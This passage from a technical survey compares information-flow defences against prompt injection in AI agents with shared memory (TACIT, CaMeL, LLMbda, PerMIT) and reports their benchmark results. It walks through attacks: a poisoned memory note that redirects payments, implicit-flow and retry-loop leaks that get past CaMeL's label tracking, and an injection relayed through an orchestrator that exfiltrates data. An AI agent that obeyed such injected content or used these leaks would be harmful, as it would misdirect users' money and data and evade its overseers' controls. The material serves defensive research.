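
AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 29 of the runs as successful attacks because the agent had opened a fixed web address. The researchers reviewed these runs by hand and found no violation, since the address carried no data and the policies would have blocked any address that did.

With the policies in place, each model completed six to eight fewer tasks. The paper attributes this to the many Slack tasks that require a flow no secure policy would allow, such as forwarding the contents of an untrusted channel to a user whom the channel mentions. Writing correct Haskell was a much smaller problem. The models needed 0.13 retries per run on average, and only 7 of 2,688 runs failed because the model couldn't produce a program that passed.

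### Tracking what a function can reach

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, which has agents write programs in Scala 3. Scala isn't a pure language, so its ordinary types don't show a function's effects. TACIT adds this information to the types with capture checking, an experimental feature of the Scala compiler.

Capture checking tracks capabilities. A capability is a value, such as a file handle or a bank connection, that a program must hold to perform certain actions. A function's type lists the capabilities it retains. A function of type `String ->{bank} Unit` takes text, returns no result and may use the bank connection. A function of type `String -> Unit` is pure, meaning that it retains no capabilities, so it can't contact the bank, write a file or send a message. TACIT also forbids language features, such as unchecked conversions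 between types, that would let a program hide a capability from the compiler.

The main purpose is to protect secrets from the model that runs the agent. A secret document arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can process the contents only through the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts pure functions and wraps the result again. If the program prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents on a separate channel, while the agent sees only asterisks. A second, trusted model can summarise a wrapped document and return a wrapped summary.

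A company could use the same mechanism for integrity by wrapping text from other users' entries. Here is a short sketch in Scala's notation, where `^` marks a capability:

```
class Account                      // programs can't create one themselves
trait Foreign[T]:                  // data that an untrusted user influenced
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Foreign[U]

def verifiedAccount(supplier: String): Account
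def recallOthers(query: String): Foreign[String]
def pay(bank: Bank^, to: Account, amount: Int): Unit

val northgate = verifiedAccount("Northgate")
val note = recallOthers("Northgate account")
```

The variable `note` now holds Mallory's note, but the model that wrote the program hasn't seen its text. The type checker treats four attempts to pay 500 euros as follows:

| Program | Result | Reason |
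|---|---|---|
| `pay(bank, northgate, 500)` | Accepted | The register supplied an `Account` |
| `pay(bank, note, 500)` | Rejected | `Foreign[String]` is not an `Account` |
| `pay(bank, "40713352", 500)` | Rejected | A `String` is not an `Account` |
| `note.map(t => if t.contains("dispute") then () else pay(bank, northgate, 500))` | Rejected | The function inside `map` uses `bank`, so it isn't pure |

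The last program would send the money to the right account, but Mallory's note would decide whether the payment happens. This is an implicit flow, and the checker blocks it. The program can't branch on the note outside `map` either, because testing the note gives a `Foreign[Boolean]`, and `if` needs an ordinary `Boolean`.

The third row shows why `pay` should require an `Account`. In the interface that Odersky and colleagues wrote for AgentDojo's banking tasks, files and past transactions come back wrapped, but the payment function takes the recipient as ordinary text, so it rejects a wrapped account number, as in the second row. But if Alice had seen Mallory's number in an earlier answer and typed it into her request, the model could write the digits into the program as ordinary text, and the checker would accept them.

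Even in the stricter version, the checker examines the program, not the model's reasons for writing it. If a summary containing Mallory's words reaches the model as ordinary text, the model might write a program that looks up the verified account of the wrong supplier, or one that makes no payment at all. Both programs would have correct types. Odersky and colleagues limit what a model influenced by untrusted text can do, but they don't try to prevent that influence.

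### TACIT's results

To test whether secrets leak, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of passwords and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injection attacks and added 11 direct requests for secrets, for 131 trials per model. The table gives results without and with the `Classified` wrapper.

| Model | Trials without a leak | Ordinary tasks completed under attack |
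|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 129 → 131 | 83.3% → 99.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 → 131 | 88.3% → 90.0% |

Utility rose with the wrapper, but this may be an artifact of the test. Without the wrapper, Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

The researchers also ran AgentDojo's four standard settings with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Each model faced 963 injection attempts, and the benchmark counted one success across all 1,926. In that case, a user had asked for a room at one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, so the benchmark's text search found the attacker's hotel in the answer. Odersky and colleagues consider this a scoring error because their policy lets users read reviews.

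Depending on the model and the setting, TACIT completed between 40% and 69% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. Writing typed programs seems to account for little of the loss. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better when they wrote Scala than when they called tools in the usual way. On a set of real software bugs, the one model tested did 1.6 points worse with Scala. The Haskell results also suggest that most of the loss comes from the policies.

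*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up system, gives the model more freedom. It lets a program call the model at any point and run the code it returns, after checking that code against the surrounding program. In the AgentDojo tests, 8 of 1,898 injections succeeded. The type checker can't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability that the task needs, a limitation Zhao and colleagues sum up as "well-typed is not correct". For example, an assistant that pays suppliers must have access to the bank connection, and the checker will accept a payment to the wrong supplier.

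### Checking before the run and during it

TACIT's capture checking is static, so it happens before the program runs, while LIO compares labels during the run. Suppose a program deletes Ben's old note about Northgate, reads Mallory's note and then tries to pay. LIO stops the payment, but the deletion has already happened. A static checker that finds an error in the payment rejects the whole program, so Ben's note is not deleted. The *LACUNA* paper demonstrates this with a program that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the caller needs a number. The checker rejects the program, and the balance stays at 100.

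A static check also covers every branch of a program, including those a given run doesn't take, but it can use only what is known before the run. In an example from *Language-Based Agent Control*, a program may open files only inside one folder, and the type checker ensures that it uses the approved function for building file paths. That function has to check each path during the run, because where a path leads can depend on links in the file system. TACIT also leaves this check to run time.

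Memory entries raise the same problem. The type checker can't determine which entries a search will return or who wrote them, so in the sketch, `recallOthers` has the type `Foreign[String]` whatever it finds. If the company wants Ben's entries to arrive as ordinary text, it needs a second function that checks each entry's label at run time and returns only those with a label inside {Alice, Ben}. The static types then ensure that programs can access entries only through these two functions. LIO divides the work similarly. Its functions compare labels at run time, and Haskell's type checker only ensures that a program can't act except through those functions.

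Run-time labels suit a changing group of users. When a new supplier registers, LIO needs only a new name in its labels. Static types would need either a separate type for each supplier or one coarse type, such as `Foreign`, for all of them.

Odersky and colleagues argue that run-time tracking has a structural weakness, because a value loses its label once it enters a model's context as ordinary language. This is true of systems that label only a program's variables, but not of FIDES or LIO. CaMeL and LLMbda also check labels at run time.

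Types also don't prevent every leak. According to Odersky and colleagues, a program could leak a single bit of a secret by taking more or less time to process it. The type checker also doesn't check programs that an agent starts outside Scala, so the researchers recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox.

### Types end at the database

None of these systems has been tested with memory that outlasts a session and serves several users. The Haskell system was tested on separate tasks. TACIT can keep variables from one turn of a conversation to the next, with wrapped values still wrapped, but only within a session. Odersky and colleagues leave evaluating several agents working together to future work.

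Storage is a problem because a type belongs to a program, while a database holds only the data. Zhao and colleagues illustrate how easily an agent can use a memory with an example in which one task stores the time of a meeting and a later one emails it to a colleague. The functions that write and search this memory handle plain text:

`setMemory(key: String, value: String)`

`searchMemory(query: String): List[(String, String)]`

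The type checker confirms that the email function receives text. But an entry written by Mallory would have the same type as one written by Alice, so it would pass the same check and go into the email.

TACIT's file functions suggest a better design. Files read from certain folders are always wrapped, and a program can save wrapped data only in those folders. Suppose the company keeps suppliers' entries in such a folder. A nightly job that merges Ben's remark about invoices with Mallory's note produces a wrapped summary, because one of its inputs was wrapped, and the type checker prevents the job from saving the summary among the company's own records. The summary is still wrapped when Alice's assistant reads it a week later. The types enforce the join rule across sessions, even if the job's author forgets it.

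However, the folder distinguishes only wrapped from unwrapped content, which is as coarse as the two integrity labels in Microsoft's framework. Each entry still needs a list of all its writers. The functions that read the store would turn that list into a type for each request.

The type checker assumes those functions are correct. TACIT's shared library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and its developers have to use other means to verify any part that uses unsafe language features. An error in the code that reads labels, such as the blank owner field described in *Entity-Collision*, could give Mallory's note the type of a trusted entry, and the checker would then accept every program that used the note.

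## CaMeL and LLMbda: what a proof of noninterference covers

TACIT's type checker depends on library code to read labels correctly, and systems that track labels at run time depend on an interpreter in the same way. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in how CaMeL, a leading system of this kind, tracks data. Their own agent language, LLMbda, has an interpreter with a machine-checked proof of noninterference.

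### A plan written as code

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents CaMeL, which fixes a weakness in the dual-LLM pattern. Willison (2025) describes the weakness in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner model never reads the notes, but the quarantined model does, and an injection in them can make it return the attacker's address. The agent then follows the planned steps but sends the document to the attacker.

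In CaMeL, the planner model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For Alice's payment, the program might look like this:

```
notes = search_memory("Northgate account")
account = query_quarantined_llm("Find the account number", notes)
pay(account, 500)
```

The planner model writes the whole program from Alice's request, before anything has read the memory. CaMeL's interpreter then runs the program and records which values each variable came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that each value carries tags called capabilities, which record its sources and who may read it. The sources correspond to an integrity label, and the permitted readers to a confidentiality label. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their capabilities and allows or denies the call. Here `account` derives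 from `notes`, so its sources include Mallory, and a policy on payments can deny the call.

The whole plan exists before any tool runs, so software can also check it in advance. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite-state machine and searches it for forbidden paths, such as one where an untrusted source determines who receives a payment. If it finds one, it shows the path to the planner model, which can write a better plan.

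*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the benefit of a fixed plan control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can choose among the branches already in the plan, but it can't add new ones. The protection this gives depends on the plan. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, with CaMeL's policies switched off, a user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planner model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever controlled the file could use them all.

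Control-flow integrity also fails when one agent's output becomes another agent's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and an orchestrator passed work between them. A user asked the team to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. An injection in the database couldn't change the database agent's plan. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner model treated the injection as the user's words, so the agent also emailed the data to an attacker.

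On the researchers' benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL. None succeeded when the agents passed untrusted values through a separate channel that planner models couldn't read. A shared memory connects conversations much as the orchestrator connected agents. If the software adds retrieved notes to the planner model's context, Mallory's note reaches the one model that must never read untrusted text.

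### Tasks that no advance plan can cover

A plan written in advance can't include steps that the agent only discovers along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all require such steps. For example, a web page might require the agent to log in before checking out. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. No attack succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks. With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 53.3% of the tasks and 37.8% of attacks succeeded. DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can approve changes to it, completed 30.0% of the tasks and let 0.8% of attacks through.

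Li and colleagues designed every task to need replanning, so the zero doesn't measure how often CaMeL would fail in ordinary work. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need it. The share in most offices is probably somewhere in between. The four models were also old, though a newer one would still have to write its plan before seeing anything. CaMeL also takes work to set up. *AutoDojo* (2026) left it out of its tests on these tasks because it needs extensive policies for each set of tools.

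The criticism is serious for a shared memory because some of the most useful entries are instructions. For example, "Large payments need a second approval" changes what the agent should do, but a plan written before the search can't include that step in response to the entry. A company could reduce the problem by letting the planner model read entries by Alice and Ben before it writes the plan, since the company already trusts both of them to influence payments.

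### The branch not taken

Garby and colleagues' first leak uses an implicit flow. CaMeL does stop the obvious version, a program that sends an email only if an account balance is above some threshold. It gives everything inside the branch the balance's label, so the policy refuses the email. But when a branch changes a variable, CaMeL raises the variable's label only if the program actually takes that branch. A program of the following shape, which goes back to work by Fenton in 1974, exploits the gap:

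```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(attacker, "rich")
```

The table follows the labels in both cases. The balance is secret, and everything else starts out public.

| Step | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| First `if` | Runs, so `tmp` becomes False and secret | Skipped, so `tmp` stays True and public |
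| Second `if` | Skipped, so `rich` stays True and public | Runs, so `rich` becomes False but stays public |
| Third `if` | Sends the email | Sends nothing |

In both cases `rich` has the right answer and a public label. The policy therefore allows the email, and the attacker learns whether the balance is above the threshold by seeing whether the email arrives.

The same trick works on integrity labels. If the first line checked Mallory's note for the word "dispute" and the last line paid Northgate, her note would determine whether the assistant makes the payment, but her name would not appear in the label on that decision.

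### The untracked retry loop

When a plan fails, CaMeL asks the planner model for a new one. The loop that does this is ordinary Python outside the interpreter, so nothing tracks labels there. Each attempt starts with clean labels even though it depends on what happened to the previous one. A secret can escape one bit at a time:

1. A plan contains a step that the policy refuses only if the first bit of the secret is 1.
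2. The interpreter runs the plan, which either finishes or stops with a policy error.
3. The loop registers which of these happened. The outcome equals the first bit of the secret but has no label.
4. The next plan does the same with the second bit, and so on.

Most information flow systems tolerate a leak of about one bit per run, but the loop lets an attacker collect another bit with each attempt. An eight-digit account number contains 26.6 bits, so 27 attempts are enough to recover it. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes on, which reduces the leak but gives no formal guarantee.

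Garby and colleagues demonstrate these leaks with programs, not with attacks on a deployed agent. An outsider would struggle to exploit either leak, because the planner model writes its programs without reading untrusted text. But when users share a memory, Mallory could ask the assistant, in her own conversation, for a program that has one of these leaks. CaMeL's design assumes that the user's request is harmless. Tallam and Miller (2025) also criticise this assumption in *Operationalizing CaMeL*.

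Garby and colleagues mention another flaw that would matter more in daily use. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a string, CaMeL treats the value as trusted. An assistant that stores its notes with a template such as "Northgate's account is {number}" would lose the record that the number came from Mallory every time.

### Labelled conversations

In LLMbda, every value has a label, and every step of a program computes the label of its result. The command `send` adds a message to the current conversation, and `recv` gets the model's reply. The interpreter reads the reply as code and runs it, so the reply can be a number or a whole program.

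The reply runs under the conversation's label, which joins the labels of its messages, so nothing the reply computes can have a less restrictive label. Two more commands keep labels from spreading. `fork` runs part of a program on a copy of the conversation and then restores the original, and `clear` empties the conversation. With both, a program can create a quarantined model whenever it needs one, so the dual-LLM pattern doesn't have to be built into the architecture.

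Suppose Alice asks for a payment and also wants to know when Mallory's delivery will arrive:

| Step | Label of the current conversation | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Send Alice's request | {Alice} | |
| `fork`, then `clear` | Empty | |
| Send Mallory's note and ask for the delivery day | {Mallory} | {Mallory} |
| The fork ends | {Alice} | |
| Ask the model to prepare the payment | {Alice} | {Alice} |
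| Send the delivery day and ask for an answer to Alice | {Alice, Mallory} | {Alice, Mallory} |

The order of the last two steps matters. If the program sent the delivery day first, the payment would carry Mallory's name.

To close the gap in CaMeL, the interpreter also keeps a label for the program's current position, which records whose data led the program there. The program may write to a conversation only if this label may flow into the conversation's label. Suppose a program is written to send "Do not pay" to Alice's conversation if Mallory's note mentions a dispute. The interpreter stops the run when the program tries to send the message.

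Adding Mallory's name to the conversation's label would protect only the run in which the note mentions a dispute. If the note doesn't mention one, the program sends nothing and the label stays {Alice}, but the absence of a warning still affects the model's next reply. Stopping the run also reveals that the note mentions a dispute, but nothing later in the run can act on this.

### The theorem

A guarantee for LLMbda has to allow for the model's random choices and for runs that never finish. Garby and colleagues count a run that the interpreter blocks as one that never finishes.

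Fix an observer with label m, who can see values whose labels may flow into m and can't tell other values apart. Let μ(q) be the probability that a run finishes with outcome q, as this observer sees it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability that the run never finishes:

div(μ) = 1 − Σ μ(q).

Now take two starting points that look the same to the observer, and call their outcome distributions μ and ν. Exact noninterference would require μ = ν. LLMbda satisfies a weaker property, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, which requires only that μ and ν be compatible. They are compatible if there is a third distribution ω, with a total of at most 1, such that

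μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q.

This means the two distributions could become equal if some of the non-terminating runs finished. Garby and colleagues derived the definition from a general recipe in Hunt, Sands and Stucki's *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022).

The first definition compared only the runs that finish, which turned out to be wrong. Suppose a program has the model toss a fair coin, and Mallory's note stops the run whenever the coin lands heads. Every finished run then ends in tails, compared with half of them without the note. Comparing only finished runs would suggest that the note changed the result, when all it did was stop some runs. Under the actual definition, the runs with and without the note are compatible, with ω giving heads and tails probability 1/2 each.

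The theorem also limits how far apart the two distributions can be:

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

If runs never stop without Mallory's note and stop 10% of the time with it, the distance is at most (0% + 10%) / 2 = 5%. In this example it is exactly 5%:

| Outcome | Without the note | With the note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays Northgate | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Asks Alice to confirm | 40% | 40% | 0 |
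| Half the sum | | | 5 points |
| Never finishes (not counted in the distance) | 0% | 10% | |

Compatibility has a more useful consequence for Alice. If runs without the note always finish, μ already adds up to 1, so ω can't be larger anywhere and must equal μ. Then ν(q) ≤ μ(q) for every outcome. Mallory's note can make visible outcomes less likely, but it can't make any of them more likely, including a payment to her own account. If runs without the note sometimes stop, there is more room:

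ν(q) ≤ μ(q) + div(μ).

An agent whose policies block 30% of its runs could therefore, in principle, become up to 30 percentage points more likely to produce a particular result. The guarantee is strongest for agents whose policies rarely block a run.

### Why it holds

The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that run code the model has just written. Smith and Alpízar proved essentially the same property in 2011 for a simpler language with coin flips. They removed every part of the program that handles hidden data and used what remained to construct ω. That method doesn't work for LLMbda, because part of the program doesn't exist until the model writes it.

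Garby and colleagues instead define a second way of running programs, which skips a computation and returns an empty value as soon as a label shows that the observer can't see the result. Let ω₀ and ω₁ be the outcome distributions of these skipping runs from the two starting points. The proof needs three facts:

- Skipping never makes a visible outcome less likely, so μ ≤ ω₀ and ν ≤ ω₁. A hidden computation can affect visible results only by preventing the run from finishing, and a skipped computation can't do that.
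- ω₀ = ω₁, because the skipping runs never use the data in which the starting points differ.
- Each of these distributions adds up to at most 1.

It follows that μ ≤ ω₀ = ω₁ ≥ ν, which makes μ and ν compatible. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

Another theorem shows that the software interpreter produces each outcome with exactly the probability the definition assigns to it, as long as the model draws each reply from a distribution that depends only on the conversation so far. A model provider that kept its own memory across customers would break this assumption.

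### Applying it to a shared memory

Garby and colleagues don't model an external store. They assume that all data sources are inside the program. Applying their theorem to Alice's assistant therefore means treating the shared memory as another labelled value in an LLMbda program, which their paper doesn't do. The labels don't have to change, because the theorem holds for any lattice and the paper's banking tests already use sets of sources as labels.

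Suppose the observer's label is {Alice, Ben} and two versions of the memory differ only in Mallory's entries. According to the theorem, results whose labels exclude Mallory don't depend on what she wrote, except that her entries can make a run stop. The first section defined noninterference from Mallory to Alice as equal probabilities under two histories. LLMbda guarantees equal probabilities for these results if neither run can get stuck, and compatible probabilities otherwise.

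The way the store holds its entries affects what the theorem covers. In LLMbda, two lists with visible labels look the same only if they have the same length. If everyone's entries are in one such list, the theorem covers changes to the wording of Mallory's notes but not the twenty extra notes she might add to crowd out Ben's. The company can avoid this by giving each writer a separate list and labeling each list as a whole with its writer's name, so that the observer can't tell how many entries Mallory has.

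With separate lists, the interpreter also enforces filtering by owner before ranking. If a developer ranks before filtering, the results still carry Mallory's name and the payment tool rejects them.

### Endorsement and the second theorem

Some tasks need a value from an untrusted source. LLMbda's `endorse` command gives such a value a new integrity label and doesn't change its confidentiality label. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, an agent sorts an incoming email into one of a few categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The email tool accepts only trusted subjects, so the program endorses the category first.

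An endorsement can't remove the label of the program's current position. If Mallory's text leads the model to write code that endorses her account number, that code runs under the label {Mallory}, so the endorsed number still has her name in its label. Only code that the model wrote without reading her entries can remove her name.

The first theorem gives its full guarantee for programs without endorsements. The second covers programs that use them, but only for confidentiality. Secrets can't influence public results except by stopping a run, whatever untrusted data attackers choose and however the program endorses it. This matters because a badly designed endorsement command could let a program release secrets along with the data it endorses.

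Integrity matters more to Alice than confidentiality, though, because her money depends on it. The second theorem doesn't guarantee integrity once a program endorses something. If the program endorses Mallory's account number, the theorem guarantees that this won't reveal Alice's secrets, but the payment can still go to Mallory.

Garby and colleagues describe two stricter versions of the command. The first marks each value it endorses and refuses any value that already has the mark, which prevents one careless endorsement from setting off others. The second endorses only values from a fixed list. It must endorse a value before looking it up in the list, and it returns the original value if there is no match. If it looked first, the untrusted value would determine whether the endorsement happened, so the endorsement would have no effect. With n values in the list, an attacker should be able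 to convey at most log₂ n bits per endorsement, but the researchers haven't proved this bound.

### The banking tests

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in the language to test it on real tasks. Randori's retry loop runs inside LLMbda, where everything has a label, so a failed attempt on real data would pass that data's labels to the next plan. Randori therefore tests its plan on made-up data, where errors reveal nothing, and revises it until the plan works or the attempts run out. It writes the final version for the real account only after these trials. The planner model may include endorsements, which it writes before reading any untrusted text.

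The researchers used the 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo with nine attacks on each, and ran everything three times. The table leaves out the CaMeL runs under attack that didn't complete.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack, out of 48 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 0 of 432 |
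| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 | 0 of 357 |

With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks and CaMeL with its policies completed 18. The proof doesn't explain this gap. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, in a somewhat looser form, and its planner model can exempt data from them by endorsing it. Without endorsements, Randori's lead with MiMo-v2.5 shrinks to 8 tasks. The 48 tasks include only 16 different ones, and the 95% confidence intervals for 36 and 18 overlap. The results do show that a language with a proven interpreter can run a useful agent, even though no model had seen its syntax in training.

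Across the three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Both involved GPT-5.2 and the same combination of task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planner model endorses whatever the file contains because the user told it to act on the file. Without endorsements, both the attack and the user's task fail. Garby and colleagues consider this case out of scope for information flow control, and CaMeL's threat model had already excluded it.

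This would be the usual case in a shared memory. A user who says "Pay Northgate using the account in our notes" is asking the agent to trust an entry that Mallory may have written. A planner model that can endorse data on its own authority would probably endorse her account number too.

The other attacks provide less evidence about labels than their number suggests. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call or a file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so a plan written in advance generally defeats the attack without any labels. Labels matter in the remaining 47 combinations.

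### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Endorsement is one response to the strictness of noninterference. Dongol proposes another, relative security, which needs no list of exceptions. It compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent.

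Suppose an assistant answers every meeting request with the user's availability. This violates noninterference, because what a stranger receives depends on private data. Relative security permits it, and also permits the assistant to obey an injection that says "send your calendar", since a genuine meeting request would have produced the same information. But if an injection also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant violates relative security, because no request would make the reference agent send one.

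Dongol proves, with the proof assistant Isabelle, that any plan is relatively secure if, before the model reads anything untrusted, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection amounts to a single tool call and that the attacker sees the order and contents of messages but not their timing. Withdrawing the tools after the untrusted text arrives is too late, even if the agent hasn't yet looked up the secret its task needs, because its memory may already hold other secrets.

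That work covers leaks, and *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) extends the approach to integrity. Here too, a quarantined model's corrupted answer can end up in a call that the plan makes anyway, even if injected tool calls are blocked.

The comparison doesn't detect the attack in Mallory's note, which contains a false account number but no instruction. A model that never obeys instructions in untrusted text would still copy the number, so the reference agent pays Mallory too. The payment does, however, violate noninterference.

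### What the theorem leaves out

The LLMbda theorem still doesn't cover several ways in which Mallory's entries could harm Alice:

- **Wrong source labels.** The theorem takes the label of each source as given, so it can't help if Mallory logs in as Ben.
- **False content after an endorsement.** The interpreter removes Mallory's name when a trusted plan tells it to, whether or not the account number is correct.
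- **Harmful text on the screen.** The checks guard tool calls, and an answer to Alice needs none. Tallam and Miller give the example of a document with a hidden line telling the reader to forward it to an outside address. A summary may repeat the line, and the user may follow it. They suggest scanning answers for suspicious text, but such a scan would miss a plausible false account number. Displaying the answer's label next to it would at least show Alice that Mallory had a part in it.
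- **Blocked runs.** Mallory can still hold up a payment, and each stop can reveal something about hidden data. According to *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015), this is one bit if the attacker sees only the final result, and possibly more if the program produces output along the way, as an assistant does. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) proposes tolerating accidental leaks of this kind while restricting who can cause them.
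- **Timing.** The outcomes in the theorem don't include how long a run takes. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and an injection tries to send a secret in its place. The same message goes out whether or not the secret matches the approved text, but it goes out one step earlier if they match. An attacker who times the message learns whether they do.
- **Repeated runs.** The theorem compares single runs, while a shared assistant holds one conversation after another. If the company's own software restarts blocked conversations from outside the interpreter, it recreates CaMeL's retry loop, and each restart can pass on another bit. One LLMbda program could handle every conversation and so bring them all under the theorem, but then the first blocked run would shut down the assistant for everyone.

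## PerMIT: confirming memories one by one and sharing the confirmations

Garby and colleagues made endorsement an explicit command that a reviewer can find, but somebody still has to decide which entries deserve it. Researchers faced the same problem with secrets long before agents had memories. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the work on releasing secrets by four questions: what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system and when. The questions apply equally well to endorsing an entry:

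| Question | A careful answer for Mallory's account number | What can happen without one |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The eight digits and nothing else in the note | The agent also accepts a line about skipping confirmation |
| Who? | Alice, because she answers for the payment | Mallory confirms her own note |
| Where? | At the payment tool | A number approved for a web search ends up in a payment |
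| When? | After a call to Northgate, and for this invoice | A year-old approval sends money to a closed account |

Sabelfeld and Sands worry most about an attacker who takes over the release mechanism and extracts more than anyone intended. Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers proposed in 2001, rules this out by requiring that attackers can't influence the decision to release. Nonmalleable information flow adds a matching condition for endorsement. As Louck explains it, only someone who is already trusted on a piece of data may raise its integrity, and untrusted data may never be the basis for its own endorsement. So if Mallory writes a note that says "Ben has confirmed this account", the note stays untrusted until Ben himself confirms it.

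Full robustness is hard to achieve when a person decides, because Alice has to look at Mallory's number to judge it, and Mallory chose what Alice would see.

Labels that Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov designed in the 1990s, for data whose owners distrust one another, also bear on whose confirmation should count for whom. Each owner attaches a separate policy, all the policies apply, and an owner can relax only their own. By analogy, Alice may decide that the number is good enough for her payments, but her decision shouldn't change what the assistant does for Ben unless he has agreed to rely on her judgement. If the assistant changed the entry's label from {Mallory} to {Alice} for the whole company, Ben would be relying on her judgement without having agreed to.

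*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system built on similar principles. Each user confirms entries for themselves, and a separate procedure determines when there are enough confirmations for everyone else to rely on them.

### One gate between the memory and the agent

For each user, PerMIT treats as trusted only the text that the user typed and the exact values that the user has confirmed. Everything else is untrusted, including web pages, files and the output of every tool. Pasted text is also untrusted, which partly protects Alice when she copies Mallory's number from an earlier answer into a new request. The pasted number keeps its untrusted label, but she loses this protection if she retypes the number.

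The planner model never reads untrusted text. Where FIDES would give it a variable, PerMIT gives it an opaque handle, a name such as h₃ that reveals nothing about the text it stands for. The handles lead to a memory that lasts across sessions, and the planner model can revise its plan once the user has confirmed something, which CaMeL's fixed plans don't allow. The planner model works with the memory through seven operations:

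| Operation | What it does | What the planner model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| write | Stores a note that the planner model composed | An acknowledgement |
| recall | Fetches an entry by its identifier | The text if the entry is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| fill | Has the quarantined model search the untrusted entries | A handle |
| crystallize | Has the quarantined model write a summary, which stays untrusted | A handle |
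| display | Shows something to the user | An acknowledgement |
| confirm | Asks the user to approve an exact text for a named use | The decision and, after approval, access to the text |
| evict | Deletes one of the user's own entries | An acknowledgement |

Suppose Mallory's note is among the untrusted entries that Alice's assistant can search, and Alice asks the assistant to pay Northgate. The planner model calls fill, gets the handle h₁, and passes h₁ to the payment tool as the account number. Any handle in a tool call triggers the confirmation gate. The software looks up the text behind h₁ and shows Alice the exact digits, the channel they came through, any unverified claims about their source, and her original request. If she rejects the number, the payment doesn't happen. If she accepts it, the tool runs with exactly the digits she saw. The software then stores a trusted copy for use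 with the payment tool, while Mallory's original note stays untrusted.

A search returns the same kind of handle whether it finds twenty notes, finds none or crashes. If an empty search looked different, an attacker could signal to the planner model by adding or withholding notes, even though the planner model never reads them. For similar reasons, a user who reviews a batch of values must accept or reject all of them together. Separate answers for each page would reveal the number of pages to the planner model, and an attacker can influence that number. The drawback is that one poisoned value forces the user to reject the whole batch.

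The gate is stricter than a company with a shared memory may want. Labels such as {Alice, Ben} allow a payment to use data from Ben's supplier register without interrupting anyone. PerMIT treats the register's output as untrusted, like that of any other tool, so Alice has to confirm Northgate's correct account number just as she would have to confirm Mallory's false one. She confirms each value only once per tool, but the gate doesn't distinguish Ben, a colleague, from Mallory, a supplier.

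### What the two theorems say

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this interface. The first is Action Integrity. Let Typed(u) be the values that user u has typed, and Conf(u, t) the values that u has confirmed for tool t. Whenever an agent working for u calls a sensitive tool t with arguments v₁ to vₙ,

vᵢ ∈ Typed(u) ∪ Conf(u, t) for every i.

Mallory's number can reach the payment tool only if Alice typed it or approved it for payments. Ordinary software enforces this by comparing the arguments byte by byte, so it holds however the planner model behaves and even if an attacker controls the quarantined model.

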